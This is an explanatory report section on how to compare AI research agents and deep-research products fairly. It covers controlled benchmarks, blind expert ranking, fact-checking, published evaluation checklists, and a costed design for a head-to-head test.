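To show that a design is better, a developer has to give the competing designs the same base model, search tools and budget. *FML-bench* (2026) does this for six AI scientist systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same type of graphics processor, and each could take 100 steps per attempt. Each system made three attempts at every task, for a total of 324 runs. Differences in the results are therefore much more likely to come from how the systems search for improvements than from their models. Equal steps don't guarantee equal cost, though, because one step can use more tokens than another.

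A study can compare models by keeping the harness fixed. *LifeSearch* (2026) runs 12 models in one harness, with the same search engine and page reader, on 203 tasks in two languages. A good result there is evidence for the model, but it doesn't show whether the harness is better than others.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends comparing a multi-agent system with a strong single agent that has the same total computing and tool budget. Meituan's experiment with models and harnesses is only a partly controlled test of design.

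Outsiders can't run this kind of test on a closed product. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) compares its research system for businesses with products from OpenAI and Google under "identical tool constraints", which meant that every system could use only web search. That system used Tavily for search, while the hosted products presumably used their vendors' search engines. The restriction makes the comparison fairer, but differences between search engines could still explain part of a lead. Without the vendor's help, a challenger can therefore show that its design beats other open designs, and separately that its whole system outscores a product, but not that its design is better than the one inside the product.

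### Evidence for better research

A claim that a system does better research needs evidence from people who use research. Experts should compare the reports without knowing which system wrote them. Because experts can overlook errors, someone should also check a random sample of the factual statements, cited or not. Meituan did neither in its product comparison. It also left out FACT, DeepResearch Bench's citation check.

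The most convincing evidence would be a better outcome for the user. A consulting firm could assign its research requests at random to two systems for a month, then count the hours staff spent correcting each report and the errors that reached clients. A laboratory could count how many suggested experiments worked. These outcomes take longer to measure than a rubric score and depend partly on the people using the reports, but they are what a buyer is paying for. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, sets out a general four-stage method for designing assessments of real-world effects around an organisation's own goals, but doesn't prescribe a test for research systems.

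### Published standards

Several groups have turned such advice into checklists. The best known for agents is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Its first part covers whether a system can succeed at a task only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers whether a passing grade means that the system succeeded. The third covers reporting, including statistical significance and suitable baselines.

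The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and none met every reporting criterion. In one test of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed contained impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, so changing nothing counted as success.

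Another example from the checklist paper applies to web research. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. After the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked, and one leading agent's score on that section was 28 points too low. The checklist therefore calls for a test environment that doesn't change after release, which isn't possible in a comparison with hosted products. Under the checklist, researchers should also describe how they dealt with unavoidable limits and estimate the effect on the scores.

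In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

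The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out technical reports like Meituan's. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the shortage of statistical tests is too large for those disagreements to explain. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

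Other standards are aimed at the people who run tests:

- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice from a group of nine countries and the European Union. Testers should score every system in the same way, but they may adapt the prompts and settings if the aim is to see each system at its best. They should also check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample.
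- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks testers to register their planned comparisons before seeing the results and to keep full logs, including failures and retries.
- VERSIO-AI, the 13-item checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, covers the model version and the settings used to test it.
- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide for developers, buyers and outside testers, published in January 2026.

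The network's advice on settings is useful for comparing products because it lets a tester run each vendor's product in its own way while keeping the rubric and the judge constant. However, the network's document doesn't cover agents in detail and refers readers to Zhu and colleagues.

NIST describes the practices in its draft as voluntary, and the other checklists are also proposals. None of them specifies how large or how well supported a lead must be before a company can say that its system "beats" another, so a developer could complete every item honestly and still put a 0.30-point lead in a headline.

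### A head-to-head test

The strongest claim is that a challenger does better research than the leading products. Evaluators could test it by comparing the challenger with two of those products on 100 questions.

1. The organisers publish the claim, the main measure and the rules for missing reports before the test begins.
2. Experts with no ties to the three companies write the questions and rubrics. A neutral organisation keeps them secret until the test. NIST started something similar in August 2026, when it launched a programme that tests models on hidden data. It covers image analysis at first, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*.
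3. Each company may choose its system's settings in advance. The organisers send each question to all three systems on the same day and collect all the reports within two weeks. They run 25 of the questions three times to measure the variation between runs.
4. Three experts in the relevant field rank the three reports on each question, without ties. The organisers remove product names but keep headings, tables and other formatting. Two judge models also score the reports against the rubrics.
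5. Other experts check five randomly chosen factual claims from each report, using any source they like.
6. The organisers publish the reports, rankings and fact-checks with intervals, whoever wins.

If most of the experts prefer the challenger to a given product on 65% of questions like these, a test with 100 questions has about an 80% chance of detecting that preference, after correcting for two comparisons. Detecting a 60% preference with the same probability would take about 235 questions. The fact-checks cover 500 claims per system, so a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, or somewhat more because errors in the same report are often related.

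The table gives a rough budget at two rates of pay. Hwang and colleagues paid their experts $31 an hour on average, and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Specialists such as doctors and lawyers would cost more, so the last column assumes $100 an hour. The table's other time figures are estimates.

| Work | Hours | At $31 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing 100 questions and rubrics | 150 | $4,700 | $15,000 |
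| 300 expert rankings of three reports | 238 | $7,400 | $23,800 |
| Checking 1,500 claims, ten minutes each | 250 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| Organising the test and collecting reports | 200 | $6,200 | $20,000 |
| Producing 450 reports at $7 and grading each twice at $1 | – | $4,100 | $4,100 |
| Total (rounded) | 838 | $30,000 | $88,000 |

The estimated reading time may be too low for systems that write very long reports. If each ranking took twice as long, the total would rise to about $37,000 or $112,000. The $7 per report is the top of Google's estimate for Deep Research Max, and some systems cost more.

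### Too expensive or too slow?

A company like Meituan can afford $88,000, but a university group might not be able to afford even $30,000. Only the most ambitious claim needs the full test, though, and some of the most useful evidence costs almost nothing. Without any new work, Meituan could have stated how many reports it scored for each product. It also had scores for OpenAI's product, so it could have calculated an interval on the shared tasks in minutes.

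Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repeated runs but acknowledge that they cost more. A team that can't afford them can report one run and avoid claiming a small improvement. Bean and colleagues accept that practical trade-offs will sometimes prevent a benchmark from meeting every item on their checklist. It is hard to say how much researchers already spend on testing, because none of the eight agent benchmarks examined in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reported the cost of running the models.

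The objection that results are outdated by the time a study is finished is stronger. Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. They had to estimate the test date for most papers, and among those that stated it, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either way, many researchers were already using older or weaker models when they began testing, which faster publication wouldn't fix.

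If 15 experts shared the rankings and fact-checks for the head-to-head test, each would have about 33 hours of work, so the organisers could publish within about six weeks of collecting the first report. A vendor might update its product in that time. The organisers could hold back another 50 questions to test the new version, though with so few questions they could reliably detect only a preference of about 70% or more.

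An old result remains useful if the claim includes the date of the product versions tested. For example, "LongCat outscored the September 2026 versions of three products on two public tests" will still be true after the next update, but "LongCat beats ChatGPT" may not be.
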